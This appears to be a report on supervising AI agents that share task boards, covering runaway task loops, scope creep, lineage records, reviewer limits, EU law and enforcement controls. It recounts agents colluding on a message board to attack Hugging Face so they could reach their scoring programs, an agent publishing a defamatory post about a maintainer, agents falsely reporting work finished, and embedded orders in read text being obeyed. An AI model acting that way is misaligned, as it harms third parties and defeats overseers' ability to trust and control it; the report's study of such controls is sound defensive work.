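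OpenAI reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A hard task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as an easier one. Difficulty may not explain all of this difference, because agents with easy tasks could have finished before they found the board.

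Training may also have caused the behavior. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and Forlini reports that OpenAI saw unintended communication between agents rise sharply during training. Wijk and colleagues could not test this explanation because the investigation's agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. Agents that reached the board also received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated these as instructions.

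To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 that joined during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, including these:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access to useful computers or accounts | 66 |
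| Exploration of an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Help for other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents had a reason connected to passing their own test, and many knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. That figure can't be applied to agents in general, because agents usually found the board while looking for a way around an impossible task.

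The count of motives is much less certain than the count of messages. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read in full, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. Nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators had no chance to question. OpenAI also chose what data to provide and removed some confidential details from the report, though the investigators say they noted any important omission.

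A second, less serious case suggests that the July board was not unique. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were using the board to communicate during a task that involved retrieving information from the web.

### A rejected pull request

Well-documented cases of agents taking on goals that no person assigned are rare on ordinary project boards. Willison (2026) describes one that began in February 2026, when an agent with the account name crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python tool for drawing charts. The request answered an issue labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

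The agent had found an open task and done it, much as worker A does. But Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers had reserved this issue for new programmers to learn from. He had spent more time writing it up than the repair would have taken. The project also required a person to be involved in any new code contribution. So the agent was working against the project's rules, whatever its operator had asked for.

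A person could have ordered the post, or the agent could have decided to write it. Shambaugh analyzed the account's activity and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post 8 hours into that period. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but someone could still have told it earlier to retaliate against anyone who rejected its work.

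The operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he had told the agent to find software projects, change their code and submit pull requests. He gave it little further guidance, apart from short messages such as "Respond how you want", and said he had not asked for the post or read it beforehand. Shambaugh believes him, but the operator's anonymity makes the account hard to check.

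If the account is true, no person chose the attack, but the agent's instructions made an attack more likely. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and "Push back when necessary". The operator also used to ask it for "blog updates". An agent with these instructions could write an angry post after a rejection without forming any new goal. The post arguably broke the file's main rule, "Don't be an asshole", so the agent may have followed some of its instructions at the expense of another.

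The file included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so the agent's aim may not have come entirely from a person. The operator said he could not tell which model had added or changed some of the lines, including "Don't stand down". If the agent wrote that line, it helped create the attitude it later acted on. A record of who changed the file, and when, could show how much of the aim came from a person.

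### Agents told to choose their own goals

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, shows more directly what agents do without an assigned task. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer and wrote about it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents have their own computers and communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. The project started with four agents running two hours a day and grew to 27 running eight hours a day. The organizers normally assign a goal, but in some weeks they have asked the agents to choose one.

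AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes one such week in October 2025, when the agents' projects ranged from generative art to news digests. In December, the organizer asked them to choose an entirely new goal instead of continuing their previous one. One agent then built a dashboard of the Village's activity (AI Digest, 2025). AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that agents given a free choice in February worked together on a timeline of the Village's history, which grew from 276 events to 487 in two days.

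These goals were partly self-assigned, because a person asked the agents to choose a goal and the agents decided what it would be. The weeks show that agents can invent a project and divide the work when someone invites them to, but are weaker evidence that agents would do this uninvited.

In another week, the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2 as their leader and let it choose everyone's goal. The other agents took their goal from an agent, but with the organizers' permission. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that they built an interactive story game and spent three days repairing it. Each of four fixes solved earlier faults and introduced new ones, so the agents fell into a task loop even with a goal they had chosen themselves.

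Agents that drift away from a goal they already have are more relevant to a supervisor. In its review of 2025, AI Village called GPT-5 and o3 "notorious for neglecting the goals we assign" and working on spreadsheets for weeks instead. No person had asked for this, but a spreadsheet can begin as a way to keep track of an assigned goal, and an agent may keep working on it after losing track of its purpose. The result looks the same as if the agent had come to prefer spreadsheets.

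Agents can also start a project because of a mistake. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a free week in which Gemini 2.5 Pro announced that it would document faults in the Village's software. The agents spent most of the week reporting such faults, although these were probably the agents' own errors. AI Digest warns that its summary of the week, which a language model wrote, may contain inaccuracies.

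### Do agents form goals or extend the ones they have?

Most of these cases fit the view that agents extend the goals people give them. The Tampere agents were looking for a value their task required. In the OpenAI incident, the discussion centered on the hardest tasks, and nearly all the agents in the sample hoped to learn something about how their work would be scored. The coordinator also lost interest in the attack after other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the tasks, as one would expect if the attack was only a means of passing the test.

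It is harder to explain in this way why some agents risked their own tasks. One had a very large budget left and worried that a risky experiment would end its chance of success. It agreed to go ahead after other agents urged it to, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." This reasoning explains why it accepted the risk, but not why it wanted to help the others. That aim may have come from the other agents' requests or from training to collaborate.

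However, the agent that first proposed one of these experiments canceled its own attempt because the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. Agents could therefore value the group's success without putting it above their own assignments.

Further transcripts might show where the wish to help came from, but they would not settle whether it was the agent's own goal. People who agree on everything the agents did and why can still disagree about that, because it depends on whether training counts as a kind of assignment. Someone who thinks it does will say that OpenAI gave the agents this aim, perhaps unintentionally, while someone who counts only instructions will call it self-assigned.

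Researchers could more usefully test how firmly an aim depends on the assigned task. If agents helped the group only to pass their tasks, replacing the impossible tasks with solvable ones should end most of the collaboration, and agents should leave a shared project once they have passed. If some keep working on the project when it no longer serves their task, the case that they have a separate goal becomes much stronger. The July incident did not provide this test, because many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on July 12. The investigators think something outside the agents probably ended their runs.

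The outcome would not change how much the attack harmed Hugging Face. Agents can do serious damage while pursuing an assigned task, especially when they can't complete it in the permitted way and have other agents to help them look for another way.

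## What can a supervisor learn from the board, and who answers for a task?

A supervisor who opens a task on a typical board can see its author, the agent that has it, its status and some record of changes. The librarian could find out in a minute that worker A filed task 45 and worker B took it, but she would have more trouble finding out whether the work was needed or had succeeded.

| Entry | What the librarian learns | What she may not learn |
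|---|---|---|
| Author | Which account filed the task | Which person wanted it, if any |
| Assignee | Which agent took it | Whether that agent is still running |
| Status | The last status an agent, person or program set | Whether the work succeeded |
| History | Who changed the task, and when | The earlier wording, if the board keeps only the latest |

The Agent Board has this last gap because each update replaces the whole task. If the words "leave the booking pages alone" vanished from task 45, the list of agents that have written to it would narrow the search but wouldn't show which one removed the words. Finished tasks also disappear after a day, so Hunt and colleagues note that anyone studying a live board also needs the agents' own histories.

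Some work never appears on the board or in the code. If an agent gives up on a repair because another agent has already made it, the abandoned version never becomes a pull request. Sarkar points out that when two agents race to finish the same task, the project's history contains only the winner's work. A supervisor can recover some of this missing work from a log of every claim, like the one Sarkar searches for such cases. But if agents communicate by email or through an improvised message board like the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, a supervisor could find that contact only in records of the agents' other activity.

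The reason for a task is often missing too, unless its author wrote it down. Worker A explained that the button was useless without time zones. If it had written only "store time zones", the librarian would have had to guess why.

### Failures recorded as done

The three failed tasks that Hunt and colleagues found listed as "done" came from a single workspace, where agents had delegated 16 jobs, mostly typesetting documents. Thirteen workers ended normally, two stopped because of server errors at the model provider, and one stopped because of a format error. One of the three that failed crashed on its first call to the model, yet its task looked the same on the board as the task of a worker that had completed 31 calls. Hunt and colleagues present this as a case study of one deployment, so 3 in 16 is not an estimate of how often such boards are wrong.

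The worker with the format error had run for 5.6 minutes and produced the PDF, but not the report and page notes its task also required. The agent that ordered the work apparently continued from the files it found. In its next task, it described the first run as "an earlier successful build". That was true of the PDF, but a supervisor who read only the two tasks would not have learned that part of the work was missing.

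The software marks a task "done" when the worker stops, but people take "done" to mean that the task succeeded. An agent can mark a task "failed" on the board, but it can't do this after it crashes. Checking the error code from each worker's run would have caught all three failures.

It would not catch bad work from a run that ended normally. Cursor's overloaded executor, for example, reported that it had finished when it hadn't. A more informative board would keep these cases apart:

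| What the software has to go on | A suitable status for task 42 |
|---|---|
| Worker A's run ended in an error | Failed |
| Worker A's run ended normally, but there is no calendar file | Stopped without a result |
| Worker A says the calendar file works | Reported finished |
| A test opened the file on a phone and found the right time | Done, with a link to the test |

The test must cover everything the task asked for. A test that checked only for a PDF would have passed the incomplete typesetting job. Tests can also be wrong, as Socket's were when 25 faulty fixes got through. A link to the test still lets the librarian see what "done" is based on.

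The Agent Board handles one kind of stoppage well. If an account uses up its model usage allowance, the software posts a task to report it, so anyone who opens the board can see why work has stopped.

### Tracing a task back to a request

The recorded chain from a task back to the request that gave rise to it is its lineage. A link from each task to its parent is part of this, but it isn't enough. Suppose the librarian tells the planner in a chat, "Show when each event ends. Leave the booking pages alone." The planner files task 61, and the agents continue from there:

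| Task | Work | Filed by | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Show when each event ends | Planner | – |
| 62 | Store an end time for every event | Worker A | 61 |
| 63 | Prevent overlapping events in the same room | Worker B | 62 |
| 64 | Rewrite the booking pages to reject overlaps | Worker C | 63 |

Every link is correct, but a supervisor who follows the chain up from task 64 reaches a task the planner wrote, with no sign that a person asked for it. The instruction about the booking pages is in a chat that no worker has read. From the board alone, the supervisor can't tell whether task 64 goes against the librarian's wishes, serves a standing objective, or comes from a goal the planner gave itself.

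None of the Agent Board's eight fields records a parent or a requester. In the typesetting case, the list of participants starts with a chat agent and doesn't name the person it was working for. An investigator could look for the original request in that agent's conversation, if someone had saved it.

These fields would restore the missing information in task 64:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Librarian |
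| Original request | "Show when each event ends. Leave the booking pages alone." |
| Source | Link to the chat message |
| Parent | 63 |
| Reason | People can still create overlaps through the booking pages |

The software should copy the first three fields from parent to child, since an agent that retypes a request may drop part of it. The software can also fill in the parent, because it records which task an agent had claimed when the agent filed a new one. The agent then has to write only the reason. For tasks filed by a scheduled bug hunter, the request would be its standing objective, with the name of the person who set it. If two tasks lead to the same follow-up, the parent field has to hold both.

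A complete lineage makes scope creep easier to see but doesn't show whether a task is justified. Worker C's reason may be accurate, but task 64 still breaks the librarian's instruction.

### Connecting an agent to a person

An author's name is useful only if somebody can connect it to a particular run and to the person responsible. To investigate task 62, the librarian would need to know which of worker A's runs filed it, which model and instructions that run used, and who operated it.

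Sarkar's tracker, grite, offers a partial solution. Every entry contains an identifier for the agent and the time to the millisecond. The software also calculates an identifier from the entry's contents, so the two no longer match if anyone alters the text later. New entries never overwrite old ones. An agent can sign an entry with a secret key, but grite doesn't require this.

A signature shows that someone with the key wrote the entry. It doesn't show whether the entry is true, which agent wrote it if twenty share the key, or who operates that agent. In the matplotlib case, everyone could see which account had attacked Scott Shambaugh, but its operator stayed anonymous. A board could prevent this by requiring each agent's account to name an operator whose identity the board's owner has checked. Public projects would lose some contributions as a result, because some people would rather not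 give their names.

### Who may give agents work

A language model receives the text of a task in the same form as its instructions. If a bug report, an error log or a web page contains text that reads like an order, an agent may follow it, even if the writer had no authority to assign it work. The writer may have intended this or may have been careless, like the people whose mistaken diagnoses misled Pi.

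The Agent Board doesn't separate reading from authority. People and agents can post the same kind of task, and the board treats their posts identically. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that a badly behaved agent can affect everyone who shares the board. They would like agents from other companies to post there too, but say it is an open question how to run a board among parties that don't fully trust each other.

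Pi's developers control who can add work to their tracker. The software automatically closes every issue and pull request from a new contributor, and a maintainer can then reopen it or approve the person. Ronacher counted 3,145 issues and pull requests from outsiders in 90 days, of which the software closed 2,504. Maintainers reopened 17% of these. Counting reports that led to a fix while closed, 26% proved useful. Among pull requests alone, 60 of 714 were eventually merged. About 650 useful contributions therefore started out closed, and somebody had to find them among more than 1,800 others. Ronacher adds that some people didn't realize their agents had filed anything.

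A filter on newcomers doesn't help if an approved person pastes in a stranger's text, and telling the agent to distrust such text only partly worked for Pi. It is safer if the text an agent reads can't authorize work. Visitors to the library's site could report problems, and an agent with read-only access could summarize the reports. Work would start only when the librarian released a task from her own account, which is an example of an approval gate. The software can check which account released the task, so a report that merely claims to have her approval would have no effect.

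Agents can also give a request more authority than it had originally. If an agent reads a visitor's complaint and files a task about it, other agents may treat that task as an order from a colleague. A task should carry no more authority than the request it came from, so the board must record where each task originated.

### How much a person can review

If agents produce 100 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to check, one person would need almost 17 hours to review them all. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours could review 48.

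Ten minutes is not much time to check an agent's work, judging by an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 36 participants had a programming agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two failed a visible check, and two had a silent defect, meaning that they passed the check but broke a requirement. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. These times include getting the agent to write the code, but each task was a single function with its requirements spelled out, so it was probably easier to check than most real changes.

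Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, although the instructions had warned them that passing the check didn't guarantee correct code. They fixed 10 of 36 defects before seeing the results of their first three tasks and 18 of 35 afterward, but their confidence hardly changed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. Only seven participants rated themselves advanced, so a team of professionals reviewing its own project may well do better than the average.

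If a supervisor reads 48 of 100 changes and catches 39% of the faults in them, she finds about 19% of all the faults, assuming the faults are spread evenly across the changes.

Attention also seemed to fade quickly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct function came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. On a board where most changes are fine, a reviewer would usually have just looked at a correct one.

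Better displays help people keep up with several agents, but may not help them judge the work. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had built to help people keep track of agents. It showed how tasks depended on each other, kept a log for each agent and flagged agents that needed a person. Sixteen people completed short programming tickets with and without it.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
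|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents running at once, at the peak | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (out of 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, own rating (out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant, although a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. Long and colleagues checked that the reported changes existed in the code, but this light check provides little evidence of their quality. If the 63% increase in speed carried over to a board with 100 changes a day, there would be 163 changes to review each day, which would take about 27 hours at ten minutes each.

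Long and colleagues also cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. Keeping up with one agent would therefore take at least six people reading constantly. Warnings may not solve the problem. In another experiment they cite, with more than 100 developers, 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted, and 56% accepted the malicious code even when a monitoring program warned them.

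Large numbers of approval requests can wear down a reviewer's judgment as well as take up their time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. After many requests, people start to approve by reflex, and the problem can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. The Socket reviewer who approved 502 changes without requesting a revision may be an example.

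*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished work and need to be involved while the agents run. Current practice may offer little guidance on how to do that on a large board. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 12 of them at one company, gave agents fairly small tasks and could usually wait for the result.

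A person who takes part in the work can still miss most of the agents' errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several others on three experiments, and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents below the lead. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person could check whether a result made physical sense. This suggests asking people the questions they are best placed to answer. The librarian, for example, knows that the June reading starts at six, though she may not spot an error in the code that converts time zones.

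### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on people and organizations. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. If the library runs the agents, the library is the deployer, no matter which agent filed the task.

The Act's main rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to these dates through the European Union's *Regulation (EU)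 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8 and in force since July 27. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality.

An agent that adds a calendar button would probably never count as high-risk. Providers of systems that do will have to make effective oversight possible. The rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that awareness may not be enough, since its participants had been warned about the checks.

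Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but not human approval of every action. The main exception is biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for areas such as law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A supervisor with 17 hours of review to do each day arguably lacks that support, although the article sets no limit on workload. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months. A deployer whose board removes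 finished tasks after a day would have to store any logs the rule covers elsewhere.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It recommends that organizations limit what agents can do and which tools and data they can reach, decide in advance where a person must approve an action, and keep people accountable for the results. Organizations can already apply it to any use of agents. Neither the framework nor the two articles of the AI Act settles who pays if a task causes damage, which depends on other law and on the contracts between the library and its suppliers.

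## Which controls limit loops, scope creep and self-assigned goals?

Controls can limit the tasks agents create, the resources they use, the events that start them and the changes they make. A supervisor who can check only half of a day's changes needs agents to make fewer, or software to block some before they reach her.

A limit is more reliable when software enforces it than when an agent is only instructed to respect it, but it still needs testing. Jiang and Lysenko found that a list of permitted tools didn't by itself enforce an agent's permissions on GitHub, so their setup prompt tests each restriction. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe software that reruns an agent until its work passes a check or its budget runs out. In their own project, they found six cases where they had written down a limit but nothing enforced it.

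### Approval before work starts

The most direct control is to hold every task an agent creates in a "Proposed" column until a person releases it for workers to claim. The librarian can then refuse a repeated repair, a new booking system or a campaign of reminder emails before any agent works on it. Reading a proposal also takes less time than checking a finished change.

Requiring approval also delays useful work. Worker A couldn't finish the calendar file until the librarian released task 45, perhaps the next morning. She might also release proposals out of habit, or approve one that looks reasonable only because she can't see what it will lead to. OpenAI's Symphony similarly leaves follow-up issues for people to schedule, but the reported rise in merged pull requests doesn't show what the approval step contributed.

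Agents must not be able to give the approval themselves. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains how a team can stop agents from adding any label that matches a pattern, even if the label is on the allowed list. A team could protect an "approved" label this way and let workers start only on tasks that have it.

### Quotas on new tasks

A quota limits how many tasks agents can file. Suppose that finishing a task prompts an agent to file *X* new ones, and the software accepts at most *k*. The reproduction number is then the average of *X* or *k*, whichever is smaller:

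$$m_k = E[\min(X, k)]$$

The table assumes that people file four requests a day and that *X* follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, which makes a board grow without limit.

| Quota per finished task | Reproduction number | Tasks per request | Total tasks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 0.97 | 31 | 125 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 | 12 |

A quota of two new tasks per finished task brings the reproduction number below 1, but agents that finish 30 tasks a day couldn't keep up with the resulting 125 a day. With a quota of one, they have capacity to spare because a third of finished tasks lead to nothing further, so each chain of tasks eventually ends. If agents always used their full quota of one, no chain would end, and the backlog would grow by four tasks a day. The quota should therefore be set in the software, not in the prompt, where an agent might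 take it as a target. Lin found that naming a range of 20 to 100 tasks made Cursor's planners more ambitious.

A daily quota for all agents together is easier to reason about. If the agents finish 30 tasks a day and may file only 20, the reproduction number can't exceed 20/30, or 0.67. Doubling the number of agents would lower that maximum to 0.33, because they would finish 60 tasks a day but could still file only 20. Without a quota, adding agents to a runaway board would make the backlog grow faster.

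Quotas on individual runs are weaker. GitHub's agentic workflows let an agent create one issue per run by default, but 30 agents that run every hour could create 720 a day. Teams can raise the limit, and one of GitHub's examples allows a planning agent six issues per run. A quota can also limit changes instead of tasks. One of GitHub's cleanup agents handles a single file per day, which GitHub says keeps its work easy to review.

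A quota restricts useful tasks as well as useless ones, so an agent that has used up its quota may leave a real fault unreported or combine two jobs in one task. Sending the excess tasks to the "Proposed" column preserves the reports but gives the librarian more to read. CleverAgents limits its bug hunters in proportion to its other workers, but this is a design rule, not a tested result.

### Duplicate checks and expiry

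GitHub's agentic workflows have an optional duplicate check that compares a new issue's title with the titles of open and recently closed issues. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and drops the new issue if the count is within a limit the team has set.

"Fix times on June page" and "Fix times on July page" differ by two characters, so a duplicate check that allows up to two differences would drop a genuine task. No sensible limit would match "Store event times with their time zone" to "Calendar button gives the wrong hour", though both describe the same fault. A language model could compare the meanings instead, but it would use tokens for every new task and sometimes be wrong.

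A new task that matches a finished one may also be the first sign of a loop. If the software only drops the new task, the librarian may not learn that the earlier repair failed. Showing her both tasks together would be more useful.

An expiry rule closes tasks left unfinished after a set time. GitHub's example for agent-created issues is seven days. An agent that reports regularly can also close up to ten of its own earlier issues whenever it files a new one, so nightly reports don't accumulate as open tasks.

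Expiring old tasks can stop a backlog from growing without stopping agents from creating too many tasks. At a reproduction number of 1.1, agents that finish 30 tasks a day create 33, and people add four. If agents take the oldest task first and agent-filed tasks expire after seven days, the backlog levels off at about 260 tasks, which is seven days of arrivals. From then on, seven tasks expire each day, but the agents remain fully occupied, mostly with tasks they created. Some of the expired tasks may have been worth doing.

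### Budgets, depth limits and work in progress

Limiting how many agents work at once can slow a runaway backlog, but it can also make a stable one grow. GitHub's *Concurrency Control* describes such a limit for its agentic workflows, where each AI engine runs one agent job at a time by default. On the library's board, cutting capacity from 30 tasks a day to 10 slows the growth of a runaway backlog from seven tasks a day to five. But with a reproduction number of 0.8, the same cut makes a stable backlog grow by two tasks a day.

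A budget puts a firmer limit on both scope creep and loops. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a test in which a program divided a token budget among three agents that researched a topic, analyzed the results and wrote a report. In 50 trials, the shares never added up to more than the total. In one trial, the software halted a runaway agent only after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40% more than its budget of 40,000. A supervisor should therefore set the budget somewhat below the most she is willing to spend.

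Retries also have to count against the budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proposes deducting them from the budget of the agent that delegated the work. Its proof that total use can't exceed the original budget depends on every agent staying within its share.

The software must also track the remaining budget itself. If task 42 only includes the text "budget: 40,000 tokens", two workers could read it and each spend that much. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) discusses a system that prevents this by using budgets that programs can't copy or spend twice.

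Per-task budgets don't stop the time-zone loop, because every repair starts a new task with a new budget. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a related result for workflows in which a failed step can send an earlier step back for repair. If each step has its own repair limit, two steps can keep repairing each other, because a repair restores the budget for attempts. A single limit of *R* repairs for the whole workflow guarantees that it ends, with at most *R* + 1 times as many attempts as without repairs. For example, five steps with three attempts each allow up to 15 attempts without repairs, or 45 with two repairs.

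On a board, the equivalent is one budget for everything that descends from a request. Every descendant task must record its parent, or it would escape the budget. Hou and colleagues recommend that agent frameworks provide default budgets and apply them along the whole path that can repeat. GitHub's *AI Credits Specification* covers a budget for each run and a daily limit that can prevent new agents from starting.

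The main drawback of a budget is that it can leave work unfinished. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore keeps a reserve so that an agent it stops can still write a handoff note.

Depth limits restrict how long a chain of delegation can get. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lets agents start further agents to a default depth of three levels, and *AgentSpawn* (2026) also proposes a limit of three. Neither paper bases its limit on a comparison with other limits. A three-level limit still allows many agents. If each agent starts three others, the tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, and if each starts ten, it contains 1,111.

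*LCM* (2026) instead proposes that an agent already working for another agent can delegate only if it states which part it is handing over and which part it will do itself. This prevents it from passing on its entire task unchanged. The paper argues that no fixed depth limit is necessary because the work must shrink at every step, and the researchers saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation. However, an agent could keep a trivial part for itself each time, and the rule doesn't cover new tasks that the agent discovers.

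### Stopping agents from starting each other

A GitHub workflow is a set of automated steps that starts when something happens on a project, such as a new issue being opened, so a workflow that opens issues could restart itself forever. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that when a workflow uses the credentials GitHub automatically gives it, most of its actions don't start another workflow.

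GitHub's rule covers more than the Agent Board's, which a worker and a reviewer can get around by starting each other. Under GitHub's rule, neither could start the other by commenting with those credentials.

Despite this restriction, a workflow can start another one with an explicit command. If a workflow opens or updates a pull request, GitHub prepares the automatic checks but waits for a person with write access to start them. A developer can remove the restriction by giving the workflow a personal access token or an app's token. A useful automatic step may need this, but it makes loops possible again.

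The rule also doesn't stop agents that run on a schedule. If one agent files an issue, another can find it an hour later on a scheduled run that the issue didn't trigger. The time-zone loop would run more slowly on a schedule, but it wouldn't end. GitHub's general limits are too high to stop a slow task loop. GitHub allows 500 new workflow runs every 10 seconds, or more than four million a day.

GitHub also limits how its agentic workflows start agents. Its *Rate Limiting Controls* gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. By the fifth round, that would be 243 agents. To prevent this, a workflow can by default assign only one task to an agent per run. GitHub also requires a 10-second delay between assignments, though this would still allow 8,640 a day.

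The same guide gives a default maximum of one for commands that start other workflows, while *Safe Outputs* gives three. These commands are an exception to the trigger rule, and a maximum of three is enough to allow the exponential growth in GitHub's own example, so a team should set this limit itself instead of relying on the default.

Email had the same problem long before AI agents. If two people are on vacation and each has a program that answers incoming mail, the programs can keep answering each other. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, proposes several rules to prevent this:

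- An automatic reply carries a mark, "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", and other programs should not answer mail with such a mark.
- A program that sends absence notices should send the same one to the same person at most once in several days, with seven days as the default.
- A program should answer at most one address per incoming message.

The first rule ends an exchange after one reply if both programs follow it. The second works even if the other program ignores the mark, because it limits the exchange to one round a week. The third prevents what programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several more. Moore offers these as recommendations and acknowledges that they can't prevent every attack, partly because senders can forge addresses.

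A task board can't just copy the first rule, since worker B has to respond when worker A files task 45. Instead, the software could count the agents' replies to each other since a person last wrote in a task, and pause the task after, say, six. The pause would also interrupt some useful reviews, so a person would have to be available to restart them.

### Limits on what an agent can write

In GitHub's agentic workflows, the agent can read the project but can't change it. To make a change, it submits a structured request, such as "create an issue with this title and text". A separate program with write permission checks the request against the team's settings before carrying it out. The agent never has the credentials it would need to bypass the check.

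The settings can limit an agent to tasks with a certain label and to particular fields. By default, new text goes at the end of a task instead of replacing the existing text, so an instruction like "leave the booking pages alone" would stay in task 45 after an update. The software adds a hidden marker to everything it publishes, which lets a supervisor find all the issues a particular workflow created.

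The checks don't assess whether an issue is worthwhile, and a single issue can describe ten jobs. A team can also configure the software to merge pull requests automatically, so separating permissions doesn't guarantee that a person has approved anything. GitHub documents how the limits work but doesn't measure how much unwanted work they prevent.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design in *PatchBoard*. At the start of a job, one agent defines the fields of a shared record and which roles may change each field. Workers can then only propose edits. An ordinary program applies each edit to a temporary copy and checks its format, the worker's permission and the resulting record. It saves the edit or rejects it and logs the reason. On the library's board, such a program could let only the reviewer set a task to "done".

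The researchers introduced 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and two simpler shared records. For the first four types, a lower percentage is better.

| Fault | Plain record | Structured record | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed edit got through | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Edit with a wrong location or data type got through | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized edit got through | 68% | 52% | 0% |
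| Unsupported claim got through | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Software stopped a repeating cycle | 12% | 39% | 96% |

The zeros are unsurprising because the program checks for those faults, but they show that the checks worked. The structured record's 52% shows that structure alone does little to stop unauthorized edits. PatchBoard still accepted 43% of unsupported claims, so an agent with permission to mark a task "done" could do so before the task was finished.

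The 96% for repeating cycles is encouraging, but PatchBoard recognizes cycles by comparing recent states of the whole record. In the time-zone loop, each round adds a new task, so the record never returns to an earlier state. To catch this loop, PatchBoard would have to compare states of the website's code instead.

These checks didn't make the agents less effective on the simulated household tasks in the main experiment. PatchBoard completed 84.6% of 630 runs, compared with 61.6% for Flock, a system with a shared board but no such checks, though the two systems also differ in other ways. In one typical run, defining the job used 7% of the tokens, and the text about fields and permissions used 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues warn that badly chosen fields can block useful work, and that software projects may need more complicated rules than household tasks.

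### Checks on the finished work

Acceptance criteria are the conditions a task must meet before it counts as done. They help reviewers know when to stop and discourage unrelated work, but they have to be hard to satisfy in the wrong way. For example, a check that "no event shows the wrong time" would pass if an agent deleted every event.

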